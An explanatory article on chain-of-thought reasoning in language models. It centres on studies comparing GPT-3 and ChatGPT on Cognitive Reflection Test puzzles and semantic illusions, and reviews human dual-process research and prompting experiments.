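# Do newer language models reason step by step without being asked, and why did deliberate-looking answers appear with ChatGPT?

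## What would it mean for a language model to think fast, or to think slowly?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The company OpenAI released one called GPT-3 in 2020, and in November 2022 it opened ChatGPT, a chat assistant that runs on GPT-3's successors, to the public. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested both generations on the kind of short trick questions that psychologists have long used to study how people reason. The last GPT-3 models mostly gave the quick wrong answer that many people give. ChatGPT mostly answered correctly, and on the maths puzzles it usually wrote out several lines of reasoning without being asked. Whether this means the newer models had started to think before answering depends partly on what "thinking" could mean for a program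 of this kind.

### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network passes all the text so far through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary to come next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris". This run through the network is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

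The stack has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass goes through the same number of stages whether the next token is trivial or the answer to a hard calculation. But the model can write out part of the work before it answers. To answer 17 × 24 immediately, it must get to 408 in a single pass. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, the pass that produces the answer only has to add those two numbers. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to a person working on a notepad, because the model goes back over the text for each new word and can therefore use it as an external short-term memory. Intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, and can then read back, are called a chain of thought.

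A language model gives a fast answer when the answer is the first thing it writes, and a slow one when it writes a chain of thought first. The model produces every word of the chain by the same automatic process as any other word, so a slow answer consists of many fast steps. A fast answer may well involve intermediate steps too, because a forward pass has many layers and parts of a calculation can take place inside them, where readers of the output can't see them.

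### Three stages of training

Developers typically build a chat assistant in three stages, and each stage adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions.

Base training comes first and uses by far the most text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting base model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

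Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on example prompts that people have paired with good answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the text is now an assistant's responses to requests, and the model learns their format and manner.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's rankings instead of the example answers. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Nobody has to write the ideal answer at this stage or say what makes one answer better than another.

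### Two systems, and puzzles that set them against each other

The terms "fast" and "slow" thinking come from psychology, where dual-process theories have been influential since the 1960s. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and people use it to halve $100 or recall where the Statue of Liberty is. System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the two labels famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. For a language model, the labels can only describe its answers, and Hagendorff and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to equate a model's processing with a human's.

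Psychologists study the two systems with questions on which a quick answer and a considered answer differ. Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), from 2005, has three such questions. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people feel the pull of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. Write x for the price of the ball in cents. The bat then costs x + 100, and

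x + (x + 100) = 110, so 2x = 10 and x = 5.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a forum post on the puzzle's history, explains how to see this without algebra. The bat's price plus the ball's is 110 cents, and the bat's price minus the ball's is 100, so the bat's price is halfway between, at 105 cents.

The error seems to come from missing the words "more than" and simply subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. The forum post cites an unpublished draft by Meyer, Spunt and Frederick, who asked participants to recall the puzzle from memory. Of those who had answered 5 cents, 94% recalled it correctly, compared with 61% of those who had answered 10 cents. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, also gave people versions without the comparison ("There are 300 dogs" in place of "There are 300 more dogs than cats"). On these versions, even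 answers given under heavy time pressure were right 96.6% of the time.

The other two CRT questions have different traps. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the pattern of the numbers suggests 100. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, when does it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, because the patch doubles on the last day, but people who halve the time get 24. The forum post cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which 32% of people solved the bat-and-ball question, 40% the widgets and 48% the lily pads.

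These puzzles are useful for measurement because most people who get them wrong make the same mistake. In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of online workers, 43.5% correctly answered 5 cents, 53.2% answered 10 cents, and only 3.3% gave any other number. A researcher can therefore sort answers into correct ones, intuitive errors (the specific wrong answer that the question invites) and everything else. A model that replies "10 cents" has failed differently from one that replies "a lot". However, the scores do not measure reflection alone. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, people averaged 2.7 correct answers on a version with eight questions. When they were told which answers were wrong and allowed a second attempt, the average rose to 3.9. People could therefore fix some of their errors once they knew about them, but on average they still missed more than half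 of the questions, perhaps because the maths was too hard.

Semantic illusions require no maths. They are questions with a false assumption that readers tend to overlook. The standard example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people say two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Somebody who has never heard of Noah has not fallen for an illusion, so Hagendorff and colleagues asked a follow-up question whenever a model gave the tempting answer. They counted the answer as an intuitive error only if the follow-up showed that the model had the relevant fact.

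A text predictor may be vulnerable to such questions because its training text contains few examples of people responding to a question by challenging its premise. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, point out that people rarely do this, in speech or in writing. "Two" would then be the more likely continuation.

### A correct answer can also be a fast one

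Psychologists have seriously challenged the classic reading of the CRT, in which "10 cents" comes from System 1 and "5 cents" shows that System 2 corrected it. If that reading were right, a model's correct answers would at least look like evidence of something similar to deliberation. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls its central assumption exclusivity, the idea that intuition cannot produce a certain kind of answer, so anyone who gives that answer must have deliberated. He argues that the evidence does not support this assumption.

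Much of the evidence against exclusivity comes from two-response experiments, in which people answer every question twice. In the procedure that Raoelison and De Neys adopted from Bago and De Neys, participants memorize a pattern of four crosses in a three-by-three grid and keep it in mind while they answer a puzzle. The puzzle has four possible answers, and they have five seconds to choose one, about the time it takes to read the question. They are then tested on the pattern and see the same puzzle again, with no time limit. The deadline and the memory task are meant to prevent deliberation before the first answer.

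*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of this type on the bat-and-ball problem. Many of the people who gave the right answer when they had time to think had already given it under pressure. Bago and De Neys suggest that in those cases deliberation verified a correct intuition. In another of their experiments, which used logic problems, people were right at once about 30% of the time and corrected a wrong first answer only about 10% of the time, according to the magazine The Psychologist. Roughly three out of four correct final answers had therefore been correct from the start.

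The share is not always that high. Raoelison and De Neys gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in a row. Fourteen ended the very first trial with the right answer, and only five of them had been right on their first hunch. The other nine needed time to think. What happened next is perhaps more interesting for the question about models: after one or two such corrections, most of them began to give the right answer immediately. So did most of a further ten participants who worked out the trick somewhat later. A strategy that had required deliberation became an intuition within a few trials. (The remaining 38 mostly stayed wrong to the end, both fast and slow.)

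Other evidence suggests that intuition can often produce correct answers. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, in *The smart intuitor*, found that people's cognitive capacity correlated more strongly with giving a correct first answer (r = 0.44) than with correcting a wrong one (r = 0.22). De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy across a range of classic tasks from 62% to 52%, a real drop that still left most of the correct answers in place.

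Researchers still disagree about how many correct answers are intuitive and what process produces them. Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that Meyer and Frederick, who published 59 new studies of the puzzle in 2023, accept that some correct answers are intuitive but not that most are. In Byrd's own research, in which people think aloud while they solve such problems, between about 20% and 80% of correct answers came without reflection, with the higher figures coming from the bat-and-ball problem. De Neys concedes that no deadline, however short, can prove that a participant did not deliberate at all.

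The weaker claim, that people sometimes get these puzzles right without deliberating, is enough for the argument about models. A right answer by itself doesn't prove that a person deliberated, and there is even less reason to treat it as proof that a language model did. Researchers can't stop a person from thinking for half a second, but they can make a model write its answer first, so that no written reasoning comes before it.

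### When the steps had to be requested

Researchers usually had to prompt the GPT-3 models to write out their reasoning steps. Wei and colleagues (2022) put a few questions with worked solutions before the new question, and the model continued in the same style. Kojima and colleagues (2022) found that examples were not necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then ran the model again on the question and the reasoning together to get a final answer. With this method, GPT-3's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

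*When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) quotes these figures. Its table shows that the lower one came from a prompt ending with a cue along the lines of "the answer (Arabic numerals) is", which pushes the model to produce a number straight away. The comparison is therefore between an immediate answer and an answer after requested reasoning. It does not show what GPT-3 would have done if given only the question.

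The gain also varied widely. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and from 12.8% to 91.4% on a task about whether a coin ends up heads after several flips. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, it fell slightly, from 72.2% to 69.6%. This roughly fits the notepad picture, since a notepad is of little use for a sum that takes one step.

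### What "unprompted" can mean

Chen and colleagues also show that ChatGPT worked through a problem that GPT-3 answered directly. They gave several models a problem about a tower of 32 blocks, of which 4 are blue, twice as many are yellow and the rest are red. GPT-3 replied "16 red blocks." Given the same text, ChatGPT set up the equation 12 + R = 32 without being told to and got the correct answer, 20.

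Calling this reasoning "unprompted" can mean several things. It can mean that the user didn't ask for steps. It can also mean that the system prompt didn't ask for them, where the system prompt is the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. It can mean that the input contained no worked example for the model to imitate. The prompts of Wei and colleagues did contain such examples, which were enough to make the model write out steps without an explicit instruction. Finally, it can mean that no training ever pushed the model towards writing out steps.

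A modern assistant can meet the conditions about the user, the system prompt and the examples, and a researcher who controls the whole input can check them. It cannot meet the condition about training, because base training includes textbooks that show the working after the question. Fine-tuning and RLHF then favour whatever kind of answer people wrote or preferred, and developers of today's reasoning models use reinforcement learning to get a long chain of thought before the answer. OpenAI published little about how it trained the ChatGPT of 2022, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the training included arithmetic problems together with instructions to reason in steps. Unprompted reasoning is therefore best defined as a chain of thought that appears although nothing in the model's input asks for it, even if training produced the habit.

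There are three rival explanations for why ChatGPT did so much better on the trick questions than GPT-3.

- Default reasoning: newer models answer better because they write out steps without anyone asking for them.
- Improved intuition: newer models answer better even when the answer is the first thing they write.
- Exposure: newer models had seen enough similar puzzles in training to know the answer pattern.

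These can be true together, and exposure is especially hard to separate from improved intuition. A model that had seen hundreds of bat-and-ball puzzles would also answer a new one correctly at once, like the participants who needed to work the problem out only once or twice.

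## What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT?

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 200 new trick questions to several hundred people and ten OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-1 (2018) to ChatGPT-4 (2023). They reported the results in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, the journal version of their preprint on fast and slow thinking. The four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest, were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The most useful comparison is between text-davinci-003, the last version of davinci, and ChatGPT-3.5, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning text-davinci-003 for chat.

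### The questions and the scoring

Earlier researchers had tested GPT-3 on the three original CRT puzzles, word for word. Three answers are too few for statistics, and the training text probably contained the puzzles and their solutions. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore used 50 new versions of each puzzle, 150 in total. In one of the bat-and-ball puzzles, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40. In one of the machine puzzles, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the question is how long 4 people take to tailor 4. The answer is still 7 hours, but the tempting answer is 4. The doubling puzzles are modeled on the original lily pad puzzle.

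The other 50 questions were semantic illusions, such as "How many dwarves befriended Cinderella?" and "What do the penguins in the Arctic eat?" Freelancers who did not know the hypothesis wrote these and the doubling puzzles, while the researchers generated the bat-and-ball and machine puzzles automatically.

The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is, to 0. At this setting the software always takes the most probable token, so a model gives practically the same answer every time. The older models received each question between the words "Question:" and "Answer:", while the ChatGPT models received it by itself, after the default system message "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers then sorted all the answers by hand as correct, intuitive errors or, for the rest, atypical. They also noted whether any written reasoning came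 before the answer.

For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 500 people in June 2023 through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person answered four questions, one of each kind, and then said whether they had used a language model or any other outside help. The researchers excluded the 45 who said yes. The remaining 455 got 38% of the CRT puzzles right, compared with 41% in Frederick's original study, so the new puzzles seem to be about as hard as the old ones.

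### From odd answers to intuitive errors to correct ones

| | CRT: correct | CRT: intuitive error | Illusions: correct | Illusions: intuitive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 4% | 70% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% | 72% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% | 24% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 95% | 0% | 88% | 10% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% | 64% |

In one doubling puzzle, for example, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave after 60 days, and the question is when the cave is half full. GPT-1 answered "a lot", the largest version of GPT-2 replied that the colony would take 60 days to double in size, and GPT-3 babbage answered about 10 days. All three are wrong, but none gave 30 days, the mistake people usually make. The small models' few correct answers seem accidental. Babbage and curie each got 15% of the CRT puzzles right, and all but one of those correct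 answers were on machine puzzles, where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the correct answer.

text-davinci-003 answered "30 days" to the same question. This is wrong too, but a model has to process the question fairly well to arrive at half of 60. Intuitive errors made up less than 5% of the answers to the CRT puzzles for models up to babbage, 21% for curie, and between 70% and 90% for the three versions of davinci. The larger models were better at language but made the intuitive error more often than the smaller ones, and considerably more often than people did.

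ChatGPT-3.5 got the bat cave right, and it took the long way round. It called the starting population P, wrote the cave's capacity as P × 2⁶⁰, and looked for the day n on which the population is half of that:

P × 2ⁿ = ½ × P × 2⁶⁰, so n = 60 + log₂(½) = 60 − 1 = 59.

Without being asked, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning before 97% of its answers to the CRT puzzles, and ChatGPT-4 did so before about 85%, whereas text-davinci-003 never did. Only one of the human participants described their reasoning. ChatGPT-4 got about 95% of the puzzles right and never made the intuitive error.

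Hagendorff and colleagues do not think weak maths explains text-davinci-003's errors, since the answer "30 days" also requires a small calculation. The June 2023 preprint by Hagendorff and Fabi gives more direct evidence. It used a different set of puzzles and reports scores of 79.5% for ChatGPT and 97% for GPT-4 over all 200 tasks. Hagendorff and Fabi also rewrote the puzzles to remove the trap. On these versions, text-davinci-003 got 100% of the bat-and-ball puzzles right without the phrase "more than", 86% of the machine puzzles when the pattern of matching numbers was broken up, and 98% of the remaining type without the word "doubles". The model could do easy arithmetic but failed when the wording pointed to the wrong calculation.

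### What happens when someone asks for steps, or forbids them?

The correct answers and the written reasoning appeared together, so one may have caused the other. In Study 2, Hagendorff and colleagues tested this from both directions.

The researchers first added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each puzzle, which made text-davinci-003 write out steps every time. Correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, and intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%. In an interview for *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023), Kosinski said GPT-3's improvement happened "from one second to another, without any retraining". However, the model avoided the intuitive error much more often than it found the correct answer. Atypical answers, which were neither correct nor intuitive errors, rose from 15% to 43%, mostly because the model set up the wrong equations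 or made mistakes in solving them.

The word "algebra" is also a hint about the method, so it is hard to credit the whole gain to writing out the steps. When Hagendorff and Fabi used the neutral instruction "Let's think step by step" on their own set of puzzles, text-davinci-003 got only 18% right and still gave the intuitive wrong answer 70.7% of the time.

For the ChatGPT models, the researchers did the opposite and asked for the shortest possible answer, with no explanation. This eliminated written reasoning. ChatGPT-4's score fell from 95% to 88%, a borderline statistically significant loss of eleven puzzles out of 150, and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%. ChatGPT-3.5's score changed by four percentage points, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.49).

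The stable average for ChatGPT-3.5 hides a lot of movement. In the preprint, Hagendorff and colleagues break the results down by type of puzzle, with the following percentages of correct answers:

| | davinci-003 | davinci-003, told to use algebra | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5, no explanation | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 0% | 42% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 84% |
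| Machines | 2% | 26% | 24% | 28% | 86% | 80% |
| Doubling | 12% | 16% | 56% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

Writing out its steps helped ChatGPT-3.5 on the bat-and-ball puzzles but hurt it on the doubling puzzles, where it got 56% right, compared with 88% when it had to answer at once. The right answer to a doubling puzzle is always one day, hour or week less than the total. The bat cave answer suggests that ChatGPT used exponents and logarithms instead, which gave it many chances to make a mistake. Hagendorff and Fabi found that most of ChatGPT's failures on their puzzles were calculation errors of this type.

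The results on the machine puzzles fit less well with the idea that written reasoning protects against intuitive errors. ChatGPT-3.5 solved only 24% of the 50 puzzles and gave the intuitive wrong answer on 44%. In most of those errors (19 of 22), it had written out a chain of thought that led to the wrong answer.

Writing out steps helped in some cases and hurt in others, and the ChatGPT models solved most of the puzzles without it. In the main test, ChatGPT-4 was free to explain itself but still answered some puzzles correctly with no visible working. The article reports these as 24% of the puzzles, which looks like a mistake, because the preprint's breakdown lists 24 puzzles out of 150, or 16%. Of those 24, 22 were doubling puzzles.

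### Examples can do the same job

In Study 3, Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether an older model, text-davinci-003, could learn to solve these puzzles at once, as ChatGPT did. They put up to 49 solved puzzles of the same type before each new one in the model's input. The model's weights didn't change, so anything it learned had to come from those examples.

Two examples raised the model's accuracy on the machine puzzles from 2% to 92%, and seven raised it on the doubling puzzles from 12% to 92%. The bat-and-ball puzzles were the hardest, and it took 30 examples to raise accuracy from 0% to 78%.

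This order makes sense given the rule behind each type. In the machine puzzles the model only has to repeat a duration that is already in the question. In the doubling puzzles it has to subtract one. For the bat and ball, write t for the total price, d for the difference and x for the cheaper item:

x + (x + d) = t, so x = (t − d) / 2.

The tempting answer is t − d, so the right answer is always half of that. A model that has learned any of these rules can give correct answers immediately, whether or not it understands anything about bats, jackets or lily pads.

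The experiment shows that examples are enough to turn a model that nearly always makes the intuitive error into one that rarely does, without the model writing out steps. In the June preprint, Hagendorff and Fabi found that 45 examples brought text-davinci-003 to 77.5% across all tasks, statistically indistinguishable from ChatGPT. Neither experiment can show that ChatGPT improved this way, because putting examples in the input is a different process from training on them.

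### Questions with a false assumption

All the CRT puzzles of one type are solved the same way, and all involve numbers. Study 4 used the semantic illusions to check whether the pattern extends to questions that need no maths and have little in common. One was "Which famous artist designed the famous church, la Sagrada Familia, located in Madrid?" The intuitive error is to answer "Antoni Gaudí" and overlook that the church is in Barcelona.

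Text-davinci-003 spotted the false assumption in 18% of the questions, ChatGPT-3.5 in 74% and ChatGPT-4 in 88%, while people spotted it in 26%. Hagendorff and colleagues note in the preprint that the ChatGPT models did this without a chain of thought. ChatGPT-4's reply about the church first corrected its location to Barcelona and then named Gaudí. These results are probably the clearest sign in the study that something other than written reasoning had improved.

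One weakness of the study is that all 50 questions contained a false assumption, so a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%. Psychologists who study the illusion in people usually include normal questions as well. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 20 distorted and 20 normal questions, with "can't say" among the options. The students chose "can't say" for about 8 of the distorted questions, but also for about 2 of the normal ones.

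The same weakness affects Study 5, which repeated the earlier interventions with the illusions. When Hagendorff and colleagues told text-davinci-003 to think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions, its share of correct answers rose from 18% to 54%. When they put ten or more solved illusions before the question, it got over 64% right. The examples could not have taught it the answers, because the illusions share no formula, but they could well have taught it that questions of this kind always contain a mistake.

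In the preprint, Hagendorff and colleagues also raise an objection to calling these answers errors. According to theories of ecological rationality, a way of deciding is rational to the extent that it fits the environment where someone uses it. Trick questions are a hostile environment, because psychologists designed them to mislead people. In an ordinary conversation, somebody who asks about the Sagrada Família in Madrid most likely wants to know who designed it, and "Gaudí" tells them. The researchers argue that human conversation depends on rapid turn-taking and would probably break down if everybody kept checking every word.

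The evidence suggests that people mostly don't notice such mistakes, rather than letting them pass out of politeness. Speckmann and Unkelbach warned their participants that some questions might have no answer, and kept the right option on the screen throughout. The students still gave the "Moses" type of answer to almost half of the distorted questions. In further experiments, paying participants for correct answers reduced the illusion only a little. Speckmann and Unkelbach also describe older work by Reder and Kusbit, who asked some people to catch the slips and others to ignore them. If people noticed the slips and chose to overlook them, catching them should have been the easier task, but it was harder.

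Part of the objection still holds, because a habit of not checking every word could be useful even if nobody chose it. But the balance of benefit and risk is different for a language model. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that assumptions built into a sentence make communication efficient, but become a risk when they are false and a model that many people consult goes along with them. ChatGPT-4's answer about the church also shows that a model can correct a slip and answer the question in the same sentence, with almost no disruption to the conversation. The objection hardly applies to the CRT puzzles, since a person who asks what the ball costs presumably wants the right price.

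### How Hagendorff and colleagues explain the change

Kosinski told Reese that the older models have no "internal reasoning loops" and can only intuit the next word. On this account, a model gives the tempting answer when its intuition for a puzzle is poor. This probably understates how much can happen inside a forward pass, but the conclusion about text-davinci-003 rests on its answers, and it made the intuitive error 80% of the time.

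Of the three rival explanations, Hagendorff and colleagues accept two for ChatGPT. They think the models reason in writing by default and also have better intuitions. They write that chain-of-thought reasoning "cannot be the sole explanation", because accuracy barely drops without it. They suspect that exposure explains part of the improved intuition.

The researchers say they can only speculate about the causes because OpenAI published so little. Some progress was to be expected as models became more capable, but the jump looks steeper to them than the general trend. They doubt that size explains it, since ChatGPT-3.5 comes from text-davinci-003 and is probably about as large. They consider RLHF a possible cause, but OpenAI had already used it on text-davinci-003. They therefore point to changes in the procedure for ChatGPT, in which human trainers wrote both sides of example conversations.

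Their last candidate explanation is that the ChatGPT models were trained on enough CRT-like puzzles to answer new ones by intuition, which they call likely. Their view had apparently changed within a few months. In June, Hagendorff and Fabi had called fine-tuning on such puzzles the easiest explanation but an unlikely one, and thought it more likely that OpenAI had fine-tuned the models on chain-of-thought reasoning in general. The published article includes the test without explanations. A trained habit of writing out steps cannot account for high scores on that test, but exposure to similar puzzles can, at least for the CRT. Hagendorff and colleagues find exposure a less plausible explanation for the semantic illusions, which are too varied for a model to learn one pattern that answers them all.

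### How far the results reach

The drop in intuitive errors was found in two models from one company, but the errors themselves are more widespread. Hagendorff and Fabi also found them in 56% of the answers from BLOOM and 63% of those from LLaMA, two large models of the same period from other developers. This pattern may depend on the type of question. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a different set of reasoning tasks, and most of the wrong answers there were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes most often, but in only 21.7% of cases.

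Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two kinds of task, and success on these doesn't guarantee good judgment elsewhere. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports on how well much newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted the effects of policies. In the harder version of the test, where guessing would be right a third of the time, they averaged 69.3%. They did about equally badly whether the true effect was obvious (68.2%) or counter-intuitive (69%), so tempting wrong answers can't have been the main problem.

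The uniformity of the CRT puzzles also weakens the statistics. The significance tests treat the 150 puzzles as independent, but a model that has the rule for one bat-and-ball puzzle will tend to get the other 49 right as well. Text-davinci-003 gave the intuitive error on all 50 and ChatGPT-3.5 solved all 50, so these results are in a sense closer to one observation than to fifty. The semantic illusions are much more varied, which makes the improvement on them more convincing despite the missing control questions.

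The prompts also differed slightly. Only the older models' prompts ended in "Answer:", which encourages a model to give the answer immediately. Some of the difference in style, from no written reasoning to written reasoning in 97% of answers, could therefore come from the prompt.

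## Do newer models write out their reasoning without being asked?

ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning on maths problems without being asked, and later chat models mostly do too. On several other kinds of task, ChatGPT answered immediately, even where writing out the steps would have helped a great deal. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and have added settings that turn this reasoning on or off. Even with it turned off, a model may still reason in its visible answer.

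### ChatGPT reasoned about sums but not about letters

In early 2023, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same problems in three ways: the question alone, the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the question followed by a cue for an immediate answer, as in the GPT-3 comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of their tasks.

| | Question alone | Answer cue | Asked for steps |
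|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 91.8% | 79.0% | 96.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.8% | 44.0% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 53.5% | 31.1% | 53.9% |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 87.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% |
| Date questions | 68.0% | about 46% | 70.7% |
| Shuffled objects | 27.7% | 30.7% | 58.9% |
| Last letters | about 3% | 1.0% | 70.4% |

Asking ChatGPT for steps made little difference on the maths problems because it already wrote them. The answer cue lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 32 percentage points on GSM8K, but by only one point on AddSub, where a single calculation is often enough.

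This is a much bigger loss than ChatGPT-3.5 suffered on the trick puzzles, where its average hardly changed when it had to answer without explanation. The likely reason is the length of the problems. A bat-and-ball puzzle takes a subtraction and a halving, while a GSM8K problem can require several calculations that build on each other. Default reasoning therefore explains more of ChatGPT's success on school maths than on the puzzles. It doesn't explain all of it, since ChatGPT's 44.0% with the answer cue is still far above the 10.4% that GPT-3 got with a cue of the same kind. (Some of that difference could come from steps that ChatGPT wrote in spite of the cue. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.)

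The last-letters task is to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Ada Lovelace" becomes "ae". ChatGPT almost always failed at this when given only the question, but solved 70.4% of the items when asked to reason. In the shuffled-objects task, three people hold balls of different colours and swap them in pairs. Given only the question, ChatGPT scored 27.7%, no better than guessing among three options. In one example, Alice starts with a brown ball, Bob with a red one and Claire with a purple one. Bob and Claire swap, then Alice and Claire, then Alice and Bob. Asked which ball Bob ends up with, ChatGPT immediately chose brown. When asked for steps, it followed the balls through each swap and correctly chose red.

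So ChatGPT could reason through these tasks but didn't by default. It seems to have written out steps when a question looked like a maths problem, rather than when steps would help. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training on arithmetic problems in particular. They count the date questions among the tasks that still need a request for steps, but their results suggest otherwise. On those questions, the request added less than three points and the answer cue lowered the score by about 22, the same pattern as in school maths. Working out a date involves some arithmetic, so perhaps ChatGPT wrote out steps for anything that resembled a calculation.

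ChatGPT's coin-flip results are hard to interpret. The task has only two possible answers, yet ChatGPT scored 20.0% when given only the question and 34.0% when asked for steps. Both scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring may have missed some correct answers.

GPT-4 also decoded words better when it was shown how to work letter by letter. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave it words in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero for most of the possible shifts. With a prompt that demonstrated how to decode one letter at a time, it averaged 32%. However, the standard prompt contained a solved example that went directly from the coded word to the decoded one. GPT-4 may have copied that format, so the experiment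 is weak evidence of what it would have done if given the task alone.

### Long sums, short sums and hidden instructions

The arithmetic habit was selective too. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, built a test called MATH 401, with 401 expressions that range from sums of numbers below ten to logarithms. After the single word "Calculate:", ChatGPT answered the easy ones directly and often wrote out steps for long expressions with brackets. One of these was

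(88 − 42) × (33 × 41) − (13 − 27).

ChatGPT worked out the brackets, multiplied 46 by 1,353 to get 62,238, and added 14 to reach the correct answer, 62,252. When the researchers asked it to solve the expression step by step, it followed the same steps but wrote 62,338 for the product, so its final answer was 100 too high.

Asking ChatGPT to work step by step lowered its accuracy on the whole test from 74% to 66%, and no type of problem benefited. The largest drops were on logarithms (from 56% to 28%) and on expressions with irrational numbers such as π (from 64% to 28%). The scoring method may account for part of the drop, because it took the last number in the response as the answer. Yuan and colleagues mention that explanations could cause scoring errors on logarithms.

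On long expressions, ChatGPT sometimes wrote out steps and sometimes answered directly, and Yuan and colleagues report that its direct answers were very likely to be wrong. Overall, it got 68% of these expressions right. GPT-4 wrote out steps for all of them and got 96% right, while text-davinci-003 got 24%.

When Yuan and colleagues put the line "You are an accurate calculator." in the system prompt, ChatGPT stopped explaining and gave only answers, although the line contains no instruction about reasoning. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 74% to 75%. On the long expressions it fell from 68% to 64%, a difference of one question out of 25. If direct answers to such questions are usually wrong, accuracy should have fallen further, so ChatGPT may still have written steps for some of them.

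System prompts can also have the opposite effect and prompt a model to reason. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, and the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from July 2024 told the model to think through maths and logic problems step by step before giving its final answer. App users who saw Claude reason without asking it to were seeing prompted reasoning. An observation from a chat app is therefore poor evidence of default reasoning unless the system prompt is known.

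### By 2024, researchers had to ask for a direct answer

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, write that ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 "default to CoT when given reasoning problems". They take this from the developers' reports and did not test it themselves, but their experiments allowed for it. To measure what a chain of thought adds, they got answers without one by using prompts such as "immediately generate the answer", and checked where in the response the answer appeared to make sure the models had followed the instruction.

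Step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with maths, logic and symbolic tasks. "To CoT or not to CoT?" collected 1,218 comparisons between reasoned and direct answers from 110 papers. A chain of thought improved accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as following a coin through several flips), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. Tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions showed the same pattern. Reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and did almost nothing for questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

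ChatGPT's habit of writing out steps for maths was therefore sensible, because maths is where steps help most. Steps also help with other symbolic tasks, such as joining the last letters of words or tracking shuffled objects, so ChatGPT lost accuracy by not writing them out there.

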